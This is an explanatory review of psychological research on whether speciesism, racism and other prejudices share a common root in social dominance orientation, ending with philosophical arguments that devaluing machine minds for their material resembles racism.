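# Speciesism, racism and the rejection of machine minds: is there one shared prejudice?

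## Prejudice, social dominance and moral standing: what is being compared

Generalized prejudice is the tendency of people who devalue one group to devalue others too. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly by asking people how they feel about ethnic minorities, women, gay people and other groups, and checking whether their answers are related. To a considerable degree, people who feel negatively about one of these groups also feel negatively about the others. Researchers later added animals to the comparison and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence.

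How well does a person's score on a racism questionnaire predict how they will treat animals, or a machine that may have a mind? If one disposition underlies all these attitudes, people low in prejudice should also be the most willing to take new kinds of minds seriously. If not, someone who treats people of all races fairly might still dismiss a machine that can suffer, and that dismissal would need a separate explanation.

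### Prejudice, moral standing and the moral circle

In everyday speech a prejudice is an unfair opinion, but psychologists use the word more broadly. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) uses a common definition of prejudice as any attitude, emotion or behavior toward members of a group that implies some negativity or antipathy toward the group. This definition doesn't require the negativity to be mistaken, so it covers coldness toward terrorists as well as coldness toward immigrants. Psychologists could therefore show that people are prejudiced against machines in this sense without showing that those people are wrong.

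A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, for example, whereas scratching a parked car wrongs the car's owner. The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society treats as having moral standing. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) lists several ways to measure it. In one, people read a list of entities (a baby, a brain-dead person, a farm animal, a robot) and pick those they feel morally obliged to show concern for. In another, they sort entities such as a co-worker, a chicken and a coral reef into nearer and farther circles, which allows for degrees of concern.

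How much moral consideration people give another being depends partly on mind perception, meaning how much capacity to think and feel they attribute to it. The more they attribute, the more consideration they tend to give. According to the studies that Pauketat reviews, people readily credit artificial entities with memory and problem-solving but not with emotions. This complicates any comparison with racism. One person may deny a robot moral consideration because they believe it feels nothing. Another may think it could well feel pain and still not care, because it is a machine. Both can give the same answers on a questionnaire, but only the second person's attitude closely resembles what the word "speciesism" was coined to describe.

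Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, and Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, brought the word "speciesism" into use in the 1970s. They modeled it on "racism" and "sexism" to argue that if skin color is no reason to count someone's suffering for less, species is no reason either. Caviola and colleagues define speciesism as giving individuals different moral worth because of the species they belong to. The word can be used normatively, as an accusation, or descriptively, only to record how people assign worth. The psychological research relies on the descriptive use. A person who knows that pigs and dogs have similar capacities and still ranks them far apart is speciesist, while a person who values pigs less because they sincerely believe pigs feel less is not speciesist on that account.

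Some studies instead measure belief in human supremacy, the view that humans rank above animals or nature and may rule over them. This view is close to speciesism but not identical to it.

The parallel between speciesism and racism contains a moral claim and a psychological one. The moral claim, which Singer argues for, is that the two attitudes share a flaw. The psychological claim is that the same people tend to hold both, which surveys can test. Speciesism could be as wrong as racism even if people who held one attitude were no more likely to hold the other, and the two attitudes could be correlated even if speciesism were defensible.

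### How to read a correlation

Nearly all the survey evidence consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. When r is 1, a person's score on one measure predicts their score on the other exactly, and when r is 0 it doesn't help predict it. A negative r means that people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other.

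Squaring a correlation (r) gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that the other measure statistically accounts for. At r = .4 the shared variance is 16%, and at r = .16 it is under 3%.

If racism and a second measure were unrelated, 50 in 100 people in the upper half on racism would also be in the upper half on the other measure. At r = .4 the figure is about 63, and at r = .16 about 55, provided the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. A correlation of .4 is thus a real regularity in a population but a poor guide to any one individual, and a correlation of .16 is hard to detect without a large sample.

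Researchers call a correlation statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large in a sample of that size. In a survey of 100 people, an observed r of .16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just below zero to about .35. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to between .10 and .22. The larger survey gives much stronger evidence that the link exists, but the link is still weak.

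### One factor behind many prejudices

A 1946 study by the psychologist Eugene Hartley gave early support to the idea that people prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others. Hartley measured how much social distance people wished to keep from 39 groups, most of them ethnic, and from three invented groups, among them the "Pireneans". *Generalized Prejudice* (2016), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on the psychology of prejudice, reports that ratings of the invented groups correlated with ratings of the real ones. Nobody could have had a bad experience with a Pirenean, so any coldness toward them came from the raters.

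Hartley's result lends some support to the idea that prejudice might extend to a wholly new kind of target. The support is limited, though, because respondents presumably assumed the Pireneans were foreign people.

In 1954 the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport called the generality of prejudice "one of the facts of which we are most certain". Later researchers quantified it using factor analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying dimensions, called factors, chosen to reproduce the correlations as closely as possible. For example, pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in chemistry and mathematics, so a single number for "science ability" can summarise much of the detail in their marks. A factor summarises a pattern in the scores, but finding one does not by itself establish that a single thing in the mind produces the pattern.

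The Swedish psychologists Bo Ekehammar and Nazar Akrami reported in 2003 that a single factor explained 50 to 60% of the variance in different forms of prejudice. This line of research covers prejudice against groups including immigrants, women, gay people, and old, overweight or disabled people. If one factor accounts for 55% of the variance in each of two prejudices, and nothing else connects them, the two will correlate at about .55. That correlation is a useful benchmark for judging how well attitudes to animals or machines fit with these prejudices. The remaining 40 to 50% of the variance reflects everything particular to each target, along with measurement error.

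Other teams have found much the same. *Structural Modeling of Generalized Prejudice* describes a general factor in questionnaire data, with similar results in pencil-and-paper and internet samples. *Does Existential Flexibility Associate With Individuals' Acceptance of Inequality?* cites surveys from Germany, and a study of eight European countries, in which prejudices against different groups were substantially interrelated.

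The strength of the factor is not fixed, however. *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports an analysis by the psychologists Gordon Hodson and Hanna Puffer of nearly 22,000 respondents to American election surveys, who rated Black people, illegal immigrants, gay people and feminists from 0 to 100. The average correlation among the four ratings rose from about .30 in 2004 to about .43 in 2020, which means that the shared variance roughly doubled, from 9% to 18%. Over the same period, the correlation between the general factor and political conservatism rose from around .40 to around .70. In recent American data, then, anything that correlates with generalized prejudice may be correlating largely with politics.

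### Social dominance and authoritarianism

If some people are prone to prejudice in general, what are they like? Researchers rely mainly on two questionnaires for an answer.

Social dominance orientation, or SDO, is a preference for some groups to rank above and dominate others. *SDO7 Scale* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015) measures it with 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). One statement is "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Half of the statements are worded against group hierarchy, such as "Group equality should be our ideal", and researchers reverse the scores on those before averaging.

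Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is support for convention, submission to established authority and hostility to those who defy it. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer treats these as three components of a single trait in *Right-Wing Authoritarianism*. *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, on the website The Authoritarians, contains the ten-item questionnaire he recommends. One item is the claim that old-fashioned ways and values "still show the best way to live". Another is a statement of admiration for people who protested for abortion rights or animal rights or against school prayer, and agreeing with it lowers the RWA score. If this version of the scale correlates with attitudes to animals, a small part of the correlation probably comes from that item's mention of animal rights.

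Social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) both predict prejudice against ethnic minorities, but Duckitt and Sibley (2007), in *Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice*, trace them to different motives. People high in SDO see the world as a competition for rank and look down on groups they regard as inferior or as rivals. People high in RWA see the world as dangerous and dislike groups that seem to threaten order and security. Among the 212 New Zealand psychology students in this study, the two scores correlated at only .09.

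Duckitt and Sibley then put the idea of a single general prejudice to the test. The students rated their warmth toward 24 groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The list mixed groups of low status, such as obese people and psychiatric patients, with groups that most people find threatening, such as terrorists and drug dealers. A model with one factor fitted the ratings very badly. Three clusters emerged instead:

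| Cluster | Trait that predicted coldness toward it |
|---|---|
| "Dangerous" groups | RWA only |
| "Derogated" groups | SDO only |
| "Dissident" groups | Both, RWA powerfully and SDO weakly |

The findings conflict less with Ekehammar and Akrami's than they appear to, because research that finds one strong factor has mostly dealt with groups that society marginalizes. Duckitt and Sibley added violent criminals, whom people can dislike without being prejudiced against disabled people. Their sample was also young, mostly female and all from one university. Even so, the study changes what one should expect of attitudes to machines. The claim that prejudiced people will reject AI is too vague to test. SDO should predict rejection if people see AI as a lowly tool, and RWA should predict it if they see AI as a threat to the social order.

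### Measuring speciesism and substratism

Caviola and colleagues built the questionnaire that most directly measures speciesism in the descriptive sense. They began with 27 statements, some adapted from older scales, after consulting experts who included Singer, and gave them to 1,108 Americans online. Factor analysis split the statements into two sets. One concerned the worth and use of animals, the other whether it is wrong to eat fish, meat, milk and eggs. The sets correlated at only −.35, so plenty of people object to speciesism in general without objecting to dinner. The final Speciesism Scale takes six statements from the set on worth and use, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

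- "Morally, animals always count for less than humans."
- Humans may use animals in any way they like.
- Keeping animals in circuses to entertain people is acceptable.
- Trading animals like possessions is acceptable.
- Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life (reverse-scored).
- Medical experiments on animals are acceptable even where nobody would perform them on a human.

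The average score was 3.64, a little below the midpoint. When 333 people from a separate sample took the test twice, four weeks apart, their scores correlated at .88, so the scale measures a stable attitude.

Caviola and colleagues favored statements that make no factual claims. They left out, for example, one saying that a pig can suffer less than a human baby, since a person can believe that and still care a great deal about pigs. They concede that factual beliefs still have some influence, because an opinion about circuses depends partly on how much one thinks circus animals suffer. Their definition of speciesism also covers ranking dogs above pigs, but all six statements concern humans and their treatment of other animals.

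Substratism extends the idea to machines, with material replacing species as the ground for discrimination. Pauketat, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral circle, describes it as devaluing artificial entities because of what they are made of, such as silicon, through a psychological process similar to speciesism. A clear case would be someone who grants moral standing to a human brain but refuses it to an artificial copy with the same thoughts and feelings. The definition assumes that the two processes are similar, but only data can show whether they are.

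Prejudice against machine minds is harder to measure than speciesism. Few people doubt that a pig can feel pain, so a low regard for pigs is fairly good evidence about a person's values. But many people doubt that any computer feels anything, and they may give an AI no moral weight for that reason alone, without any prejudice against silicon.

### Holding a third thing constant

Two attitudes can correlate only because each is tied to a third. A partial correlation is the correlation left between two measures after a third has been held constant statistically. In effect it compares people who have the same score on the third measure. For measures A and B, with C held constant, the formula is:

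partial r = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)]

If A and B correlate at .30, and C correlates with A at .50 and with B at .60, then holding C constant reduces the correlation between A and B to zero, because the formula subtracts the product of .50 and .60 from .30. Similarly, when Caviola and colleagues held social dominance orientation (SDO) constant, the correlation between speciesism and racism fell from .32 to .01.

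A preference for hierarchy may cause both speciesism and racism, but the data also fit other explanations. A person who agrees that some groups "are simply inferior" has nearly expressed a racist opinion, so controlling for SDO also removes part of the racism being measured. Attitudes to animals could instead shape the preference for hierarchy, if a child who learns that humans may do as they like with animals comes to see ranking as natural everywhere. Politics, upbringing or sex might influence all the scores.

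The way people answer questionnaires can itself create a correlation. In the 1950s, measures of authoritarianism and prejudice correlated very strongly, but Duckitt and Sibley note that Altemeyer later showed these correlations to be somewhat inflated, partly because some respondents agree with any statement they are shown. Researchers usually correct for this with reverse-scored items, but these don't show which attitude influences the other. To test that, a researcher has to change one attitude, ideally in a randomly chosen half of the participants, and see whether the other changes too.

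## Speciesism as part of a general prejudice: the evidence on animals

The psychologists Kristof Dhont and Gordon Hodson have made the fullest case that speciesism belongs with racism and sexism. They argue that people who want some human groups to rank above others usually also want humans to rank above animals, and that this wish for hierarchy explains why speciesism tends to occur together with prejudice against other people. Hodson and the psychologist Kimberly Costello add that a low opinion of animals gives people a way to demean other people.

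Surveys provide fairly strong evidence that people who dislike ethnic minorities also tend to care less about animals. This link is weaker than the links between prejudices against different human groups, and the surveys cannot establish what causes it.

### How a wish for hierarchy could extend to animals

*Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (Dhont, Hodson and Leite, 2016) calls its account the Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model (SD-HARM). The model extends social dominance theory, which the psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto developed to explain why societies keep some groups below others. According to that theory, people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) favor practices that preserve the ranking and adopt beliefs that make those practices look fair. For example, someone who believes a minority is lazy can regard its poverty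 as deserved.

Sidanius and Pratto held that this happens however people define the groups. Dhont and colleagues apply the claim to animals, which they describe as "perhaps the quintessential low-status outgroup". They argue that the belief that animals exist for human use makes factory farming seem acceptable, just as racist beliefs make discrimination seem acceptable, and that both beliefs appeal to the same people.

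A survey can test this model. If ethnic prejudice and speciesism are correlated only because both express a preference for hierarchy, then among people with the same SDO score, those with more ethnic prejudice should be no more speciesist than the rest. Sidanius and Pratto had already applied this reasoning to politics. In large samples from the United States, Sweden and Israel, the correlation between racism and political conservatism largely disappeared once they controlled for SDO.

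Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is a rival explanation. Eating meat and hunting are old customs in most Western countries, so people might defend them out of attachment to tradition, without wanting to dominate anyone. Dhont and colleagues therefore also measured RWA.

### How a low opinion of animals could harm people

Costello and Hodson's interspecies model of prejudice concerns dehumanization, or seeing other people as less than fully human. The model starts from the belief that a wide divide separates humans from animals, with humans on top. For people who believe this, likening a group to animals puts the group below the divide, where harsh treatment already seems acceptable. An insult like "rats" works only if the speaker and the audience think little of rats. *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations* (Dhont, Hodson and colleagues,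 2014) quotes the psychologist Scott Plous as saying that treating people like animals "would lose its meaning if animals were treated well".

The two models are compatible, since someone who wants hierarchy may also see a wide divide between humans and animals. But in SD-HARM, the desire for hierarchy causes low regard for both animals and minorities, whereas in the interspecies model, low regard for animals itself contributes to prejudice against people. If it does so directly, the two attitudes should remain somewhat correlated even among people with equal SDO scores.

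Costello's master's thesis, *Re-huminization*, found that people who thought humans superior to other animals were more prejudiced against immigrants, and that their dehumanization of immigrants statistically accounted for the connection. The interspecies model predicts this pattern. According to Faunalytics' *Explaining Dehumanization Among Children*, which summarizes a 2014 paper by Costello and Hodson, white children credited Black children with fewer "uniquely human" characteristics, and those who saw a wider divide between humans and animals were more racially prejudiced. Dhont and colleagues add that children believed more strongly in human supremacy if their parents scored high on SDO.

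However, narrowing the perceived divide between humans and animals may not be enough to reduce open dehumanization. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (2024) described animals to participants as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Children and adults then saw animals as more similar to humans, but were just as ready as before to liken an outgroup to animals.

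### Four surveys in four countries

Dhont, Hodson and colleagues first tested the social dominance explanation on 191 psychology students in Canada. The students rated how favorably they felt toward immigrants, Black people, Muslims and other minorities. They also answered six items on social dominance orientation (SDO) and eight on animals, such as "There is nothing wrong with killing animals for their fur".

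Dhont and colleagues then ran three more surveys. The first sample was 118 Belgian psychology students, 85% of them women. The British sample was 198 people, mostly students, plus some of their parents. The American sample was 573 white adults from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The team then pooled the results of all four surveys in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives larger samples more weight.

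| Sample | People | Prejudice with speciesism | SDO with prejudice | SDO with speciesism | Prejudice with speciesism, SDO held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 191 | .34 | .45 | .56 | .12 |
| Belgium | 118 | .32 | .56 | .40 | .13 |
| UK | 198 | .19 | .53 | .37 | .00 |
| US | 573 | .21 | .42 | .40 | .04 |
| Average | 1,080 | .24 | .46 | .43 | .06 |

The Belgian figures show how the last column comes about:

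(.32 − .56 × .40) ÷ √[(1 − .56²)(1 − .40²)] = .096 ÷ .759 ≈ .13

If SDO were the only thing connecting ethnic prejudice with speciesism, the two would correlate at .56 × .40, or about .22. The observed correlation was .32, so SDO leaves about .10 unexplained, which corresponds to a partial correlation of .13. In the British sample, the product is .53 × .37, or .20, and the observed correlation was .19, so SDO can account for all of it.

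In the Belgian data, SDO and speciesism still correlated at .28 when the team held ethnic prejudice constant, and SDO and ethnic prejudice still correlated at .49 when the team held speciesism constant. Of the three variables, then, only SDO can account statistically for the correlation between the other two.

RWA was a much weaker explanation. It correlated with speciesism at between .24 and .29 in the three later surveys, but once the researchers held SDO constant, the remaining association was not distinguishable from zero. In the American survey, however, people who called themselves conservative were more speciesist even after the researchers allowed for both SDO and RWA. Dhont and colleagues suggest that animal rights has become a left-wing cause and that some conservatives may reject it for that reason alone.

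RWA did help to predict hostility toward people who speak up for animals. Dhont and colleagues asked people in Britain and the United States whether vegetarianism threatens their country's customs and traditions. People high in RWA or SDO were more likely to think so. Those who saw a threat were also more prejudiced against ethnic minorities, with correlations of .29 in Britain and .32 in the United States. Animals cannot organize against humans, so the researchers suggest that people who feel the hierarchy is under threat direct their hostility at vegetarians and vegans instead.

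The basic link appeared in all four countries, but it is modest. At r = .24, about 58 in 100 people in the upper half on ethnic prejudice would also be in the upper half on speciesism, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The two largest samples gave the weakest correlations. All four countries are Western, and the samples were mostly students and online workers.

It is less certain that SDO explains the whole link. In each survey, the correlation that remained after controlling for SDO was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero. The Belgian figure of .13, from 118 people, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.05 to .30. For the four samples together, the range is from just below zero to about .12. SDO therefore accounts for most of the link, and possibly all of it.

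Questionnaires measure a person's preference for hierarchy imperfectly, so controlling for it removes too little of its influence. Correcting the Belgian result for the reliability of its SDO scale (.89) lowers the remaining correlation from .13 to about .09. This suggests that any direct effect of contempt for animals on contempt for people, as described by the interspecies model, is small. However, the surveys mostly asked about the use of animals, not about how wide a divide people see between animals and humans.

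### Sexism, homophobia and empathy

Dhont and colleagues measured only prejudice against ethnic groups. Caviola and colleagues tested a wider range of prejudices in their third study, in which they gave 242 Americans the Speciesism Scale and several established questionnaires online.

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | With SDO held constant |
|---|---|---|
| SDO | .42 | – |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
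| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| RWA | .14 | −.08 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

The fall in the racism correlation looks like the best support yet for SD-HARM, although holding SDO constant also removed much of the variation in racism. The size of the fall implies, by the partial correlation formula, that SDO and racism correlated at about .75 in this sample. This objection applies less to the four surveys by Dhont, Hodson and their colleagues, where SDO and ethnic prejudice correlated at only .42 to .56.

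The link between speciesism and homophobia is weak. Caviola and colleagues ran many tests, so they set a stricter threshold for significance (p below .006). A correlation of .17 among 242 people has a p-value of about .008, which just misses that threshold.

The link between sexism and speciesism remained after controlling for SDO, so something else must also connect them. One possibility is the respondent's sex. Men averaged 3.82 on the Speciesism Scale and women 2.91, and men may also score higher on a sexism questionnaire that asks whether women still face discrimination.

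Empathic concern has the strongest correlation in the table. The questionnaire measures it with statements such as feeling protective toward people who are being taken advantage of. More empathic people were less speciesist, and most of this link remained among people with equal SDO scores. Caviola and colleagues conclude that empathy can lead people to reject speciesism independently of SDO. A person may think little of animals because they like hierarchy, or because the suffering of others doesn't move them much.

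### From questionnaires to donations

Do answers on the Speciesism Scale have anything to do with what people do? In their fourth study, Caviola and colleagues asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between pairs of charities. The researchers then gave away $100 of real money in the same proportions. Each charity could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10, and the charities in a pair differed only in whom they helped:

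- Humans received 68 points on average and animals 32.
- Humans with severe mental disabilities received 72 points and chimpanzees 28.
- Dogs received 69 points and pigs 31.

The participants also rated how intelligent each kind of being is and how much it can suffer, in what the researchers presented as a biology quiz. They rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than severely disabled humans (67 versus 54 on a scale from 0 to 100) and about equally able to suffer. Most of the money still went to the humans, so beliefs about intelligence and suffering cannot explain that choice.

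Scores on the Speciesism Scale helped to predict how people divided the points in all three cases, even after the researchers controlled for those beliefs, SDO, empathy and demographic differences. Adding the scale explained a further 17% of the variance in donations for humans against animals, and a further 7% for each of the other two pairs. These results suggest that some people give animals less weight because they are animals, and not only because of what they think animals can feel. Further studies reviewed in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* support this interpretation. People gave humans more protection than they gave animals with higher cognitive capacities, even when those humans could not suffer.

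Beliefs and values are hard to separate completely, though. Participants who were more speciesist rated animals as less able to suffer, and they may have come to believe this because it suits them.

The same study contains two findings that fit SD-HARM poorly. SDO accounts well for correlations between questionnaires, but it did not predict how people divided the donation points in any of the three cases. Speciesism was also unrelated to prejudice against disabled people (r = −.04), although people who favor hierarchy should typically be prejudiced against low-status groups such as this one.

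A fifth study fits the idea of a general prejudice even less well. Caviola and colleagues let 99 students at a British university choose one of two organizations to help by giving feedback on its campaign. One seeks legal rights for chimpanzees and the other houses homeless people. As expected, the 33 students who helped the chimpanzee campaign were less speciesist than the 66 who helped the homelessness campaign. But they scored higher on SDO (2.72 against 2.14) and lower on empathic concern.

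Contrary to a simple reading of SD-HARM, the students who most favored hierarchy were not the least willing to help chimpanzees. This is probably because the alternative was to help homeless people, whom these students may look down on even more. SDO and speciesism can therefore have opposite effects on whom people choose to help when a low-status human group competes with animals for help.

### Larger and more representative samples

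Students and online workers are a narrow sample for claims about people in general. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) used existing surveys of broader populations. The larger one, the European Values Survey of 2008, covered 56,759 people in 46 countries. Interviewers showed them a list of 15 groups and asked which ones they would not want as neighbors. The survey also asked whether "humans were meant to rule over nature", on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

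People who didn't want a neighbor of another race agreed more that humans were meant to rule. Their odds of giving a stronger answer were 1.28 times those of other people, or 1.22 times after Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religiosity and politics. With odds 1.28 times as high, if 50 in 100 people who accept such neighbors agree, about 56 in 100 of those who reject them would agree.

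Jaeger also counted how many marginalized groups each person rejected, including immigrants, Jews, gay people and drug addicts. An increase of one standard deviation in this count was associated with 14% higher odds of a stronger belief in human rule over nature, or 12% after the controls. This corresponds to a correlation of only about .07. Rejection of groups that society doesn't usually marginalize, such as Christians and large families, had no significant link with this belief.

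The figures don't support Jaeger's conclusion that racial prejudice has the strongest connection with human supremacy beliefs. The coefficient for race (.244) compares people who said yes with people who said no, while the coefficient for marginalized groups (.133) is for a change of one standard deviation. A yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the coefficient for race is at most .122 per standard deviation, which is smaller than the one for marginalized groups.

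A larger weakness is that the European survey measured belief in human supremacy with one item. A single answer is noisy, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. The item also mentions nature, not animals, and the words "meant to" suggest a divine plan. Religious people agreed with it more than others did, and this gap was nearly as large as the gap between people who rejected neighbors of another race and those who did not.

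Jaeger's second study used data from 2012 on 1,566 Dutch adults, whose average age was 59. It has better measures. Five items covered attitudes to immigrants and people of foreign descent, and eleven measures covered meat, from moral beliefs to what people ate. All eleven correlated with prejudice in the expected direction, with strengths between .08 and .22:

| Measure | Correlation with anti-immigrant prejudice |
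|---|---|
| Positive attitude to conventionally produced meat | .22 |
| Willing to eat meat substitutes weekly | −.22 |
| Discomfort about meat production | −.17 |
| Describes oneself as a meat-eater | .16 |
| Frequency of eating meat | .12 |
| Considers such meat morally acceptable | .09 |
| Guilt about meat production | −.08 |

Eight of the eleven links remained significant after Jaeger controlled for demographic factors and politics. A one-standard-deviation increase in prejudice was associated with 29% higher odds of describing oneself as a meat-eater, roughly the difference between 59 and 65 meat-eaters in 100 people. The link between prejudice and the belief that meat production is morally acceptable was among the three that were no longer significant. This matters because that belief was the most direct measure of moral judgment, whereas people's diets also depend on habit, money and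 what their families cook.

Jaeger's results make it unlikely that the link between the two attitudes is limited to students or English-speaking countries, but they also suggest that it is small in the general population. Jaeger notes that prejudice against other people would probably not be among the best predictors of speciesism. Neither survey measured SDO, so they cannot test whether a preference for hierarchy explains the link. Both surveys are also European and more than a decade old.

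### How much of speciesism is general prejudice?

As a rough calculation, suppose Ekehammar and Akrami's general factor explains 55% of the variance in ethnic prejudice, and nothing else connects ethnic prejudice with speciesism. The correlation between the two attitudes then equals the product of their correlations with the factor.

Ethnic prejudice correlates with the factor at √.55, or .74. To produce the meta-analysis's average correlation of .24, speciesism must correlate with the factor at .24 ÷ .74, or .32. Squaring .32 gives the share of variation in speciesism that the factor explains, about 10%. The same calculation with the correlation of .41 between speciesism and sexism gives about 31%. General prejudice would then explain between a tenth and a third of the variation in speciesism, compared with more than half for typical prejudices against human groups. These estimates are rough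 because they mix different samples and questionnaires, but they place speciesism at the edge of the cluster of prejudices.

The result also depends on which human groups a survey asks about. In 2019, the psychologist Lynne Jackson compared attitudes to a wide range of groups in two samples of university students. According to *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals* (Krings, Dhont and Salmen, 2021), students who were more speciesist felt more negatively about low-status groups and groups that challenge the social hierarchy, but not about high-status groups such as bankers. This fits a preference for hierarchy better than a general dislike of outsiders.

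Accounts differ on how far SDO explains Jackson's results. Krings and colleagues write that it explained the relation between speciesism and negative attitudes to these groups. Jaeger notes that a significant link remained after controlling for SDO. Both can be right if SDO accounted for a large part of the link but not all of it. In that case, Jackson's results differ from those of Dhont and his colleagues, who found no significant link among their students after controlling for SDO.

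Status also seems to matter among animals. Krings and colleagues surveyed 196 and then 256 British adults about their moral concern for different animals. Participants tended to care more about pets than about farm animals, but in the first survey the gap was 1.34 points on a seven-point scale among people who believed strongly in human supremacy and 0.69 among those who believed in it weakly. The pattern held in the second survey after the researchers controlled for SDO. People who believe in human supremacy thus seem to devalue low-status animals in particular, much as people high in SDO devalue low-status humans.

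Ordinary people seem to expect speciesists to be prejudiced in other ways. Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Speciesism, generalized prejudice and perceptions of prejudiced others*, described a person to participants as either high or low in speciesism, and did the same for racism, sexism and homophobia. Participants thought worse of the speciesist and expected that person to score higher on social dominance orientation (SDO) and to hold other prejudices. These expectations could reflect experience of real people, or a halo effect, in which people who dislike someone for one reason assume other faults.

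Yet people tend to reject the idea when it is presented to them as a theory. In Costello's dissertation, *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*, laypeople strongly denied that the divide between humans and animals was a probable cause of dehumanization. They may expect bad attitudes to occur together without believing that one causes the other.

### What a vanishing correlation leaves open

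The strongest argument for SD-HARM is that the link between ethnic prejudice and speciesism nearly disappears once researchers hold SDO constant. But it would also disappear if one attitude caused the other by way of SDO. Ethnic prejudice might lead people to favor hierarchy in general and so make them speciesist, or the chain might run in the opposite direction, from speciesism to ethnic prejudice. In each case, the correlation between the two attitudes equals the product of their correlations with SDO, so holding SDO constant reduces it to zero. Dhont and colleagues acknowledge that their test is statistically equivalent to one for a chain of causes. Their checks with the variables in other roles show that SDO is statistically the middle variable, as it would be under any of these explanations.

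If speciesism comes first, much of the interspecies model survives, because contempt for animals then contributes to prejudice against people by encouraging a preference for hierarchy. Studies that follow people over time can help establish which comes first. Krings and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which belief in human supremacy predicted lower moral concern for animals later. But that study links two attitudes to animals and doesn't show whether either affects attitudes to people.

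SDO might also be a proxy for a deeper trait, such as low empathy. If low empathy makes people comfortable with hierarchy and indifferent to both minorities and animals, controlling for SDO will weaken the link between the two kinds of indifference even if SDO causes neither.

Dhont and colleagues raise another doubt about their own model. People high in SDO may care only about ranking human groups. If animals gained status, it would become harder to demean people by comparing them to animals, so someone who wants to keep certain people down has a reason to keep animals down too. Speciesism would then be a by-product of rivalry between humans. If people high in SDO want to dominate in general, we would expect them to look down on any new kind of being they can rank below themselves, but if they care only about ranking humans, we would expect them to oppose it only when its status affects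 that ranking.

A study by the psychologists Taciano Milfont and Chris Sibley on attitudes to mining gives this doubt some support. SDO predicted support for a new mine when only high-status groups would benefit, but not when low-status groups would benefit too. People high in SDO apparently cared more about who gained from the mine than about dominating nature. Dhont and colleagues propose a similar test for animals, which would compare how people react to raising animals' status when this affects human groups and when it does not.

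## The view that the same prejudice extends to machines

A machine that may have a mind would be a new kind of being for people to rank, so people's attitudes towards it could show whether the wish for hierarchy extends beyond human groups. Researchers at the Sentience Institute expect that it does. Pauketat classes both speciesism and substratism, the devaluing of an AI because of its material, as "prejudiced attitudes towards nonhumans". Social dominance orientation (SDO) underlies speciesism, which helps to keep animals outside the moral circle. Pauketat thinks substratism probably helps to keep artificial beings outside it too.

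Several philosophers hold that rejecting a mind because of what it is made of would be the same moral mistake as racism. Psychologists add that people respond to computers and robots in many of the ways they respond to other people, and sometimes treat the machines as outsiders.

### The moral analogy with racism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the analogy early, in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001). He holds that it makes no moral difference whether somebody runs on silicon or biological tissue, as long as this does not affect functionality or consciousness. "Carbon-chauvinism", he writes, "is objectionable on the same grounds as racism." He adds that deliberate design does not lower a being's moral status either. Bostrom later defended both principles with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

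The condition about functionality and consciousness is essential to Bostrom's principle. Someone who cares less about an exact artificial copy of a human mind than about the original can cite only the silicon as a reason, much as a racist can cite only skin color. But if silicon cannot support consciousness, no such copy could exist and the principle would never apply. One can therefore accept the principle and still believe that no computer will ever feel anything.

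Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, turn the analogy into a formal argument. They have in mind an AI that reasons as broadly as a human and has a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. The argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that justifies this.
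2. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant respect.

If both premises are true, some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do.

Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary. The premise is also the basis for what Schwitzgebel and Garza call the Difference Test. Anyone who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to name the difference that justifies the ranking, and anyone who cannot may be suspected of bias. Opponents of racism and sexism have long reasoned this way.

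The second premise depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that a being's moral status depends directly only on its psychological and social properties, meaning what it can think and feel and how it is related to others. On their view, its body and what it is made of matter only through their effects on these properties. They note that the well-known modern secular theories of moral status all rely on properties of this kind.

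They also argue from gradual replacement. Nobody loses rights by getting an artificial leg, and presumably nobody would lose rights by getting a small artificial brain part that did exactly what the old part did and didn't affect the person's relationships. Surgeons could in principle repeat the operation until nothing natural remained. The resulting being would be wholly artificial but would have the same rights the person had at the start. This argument assumes that consciousness would survive the replacement, which some philosophers doubt.

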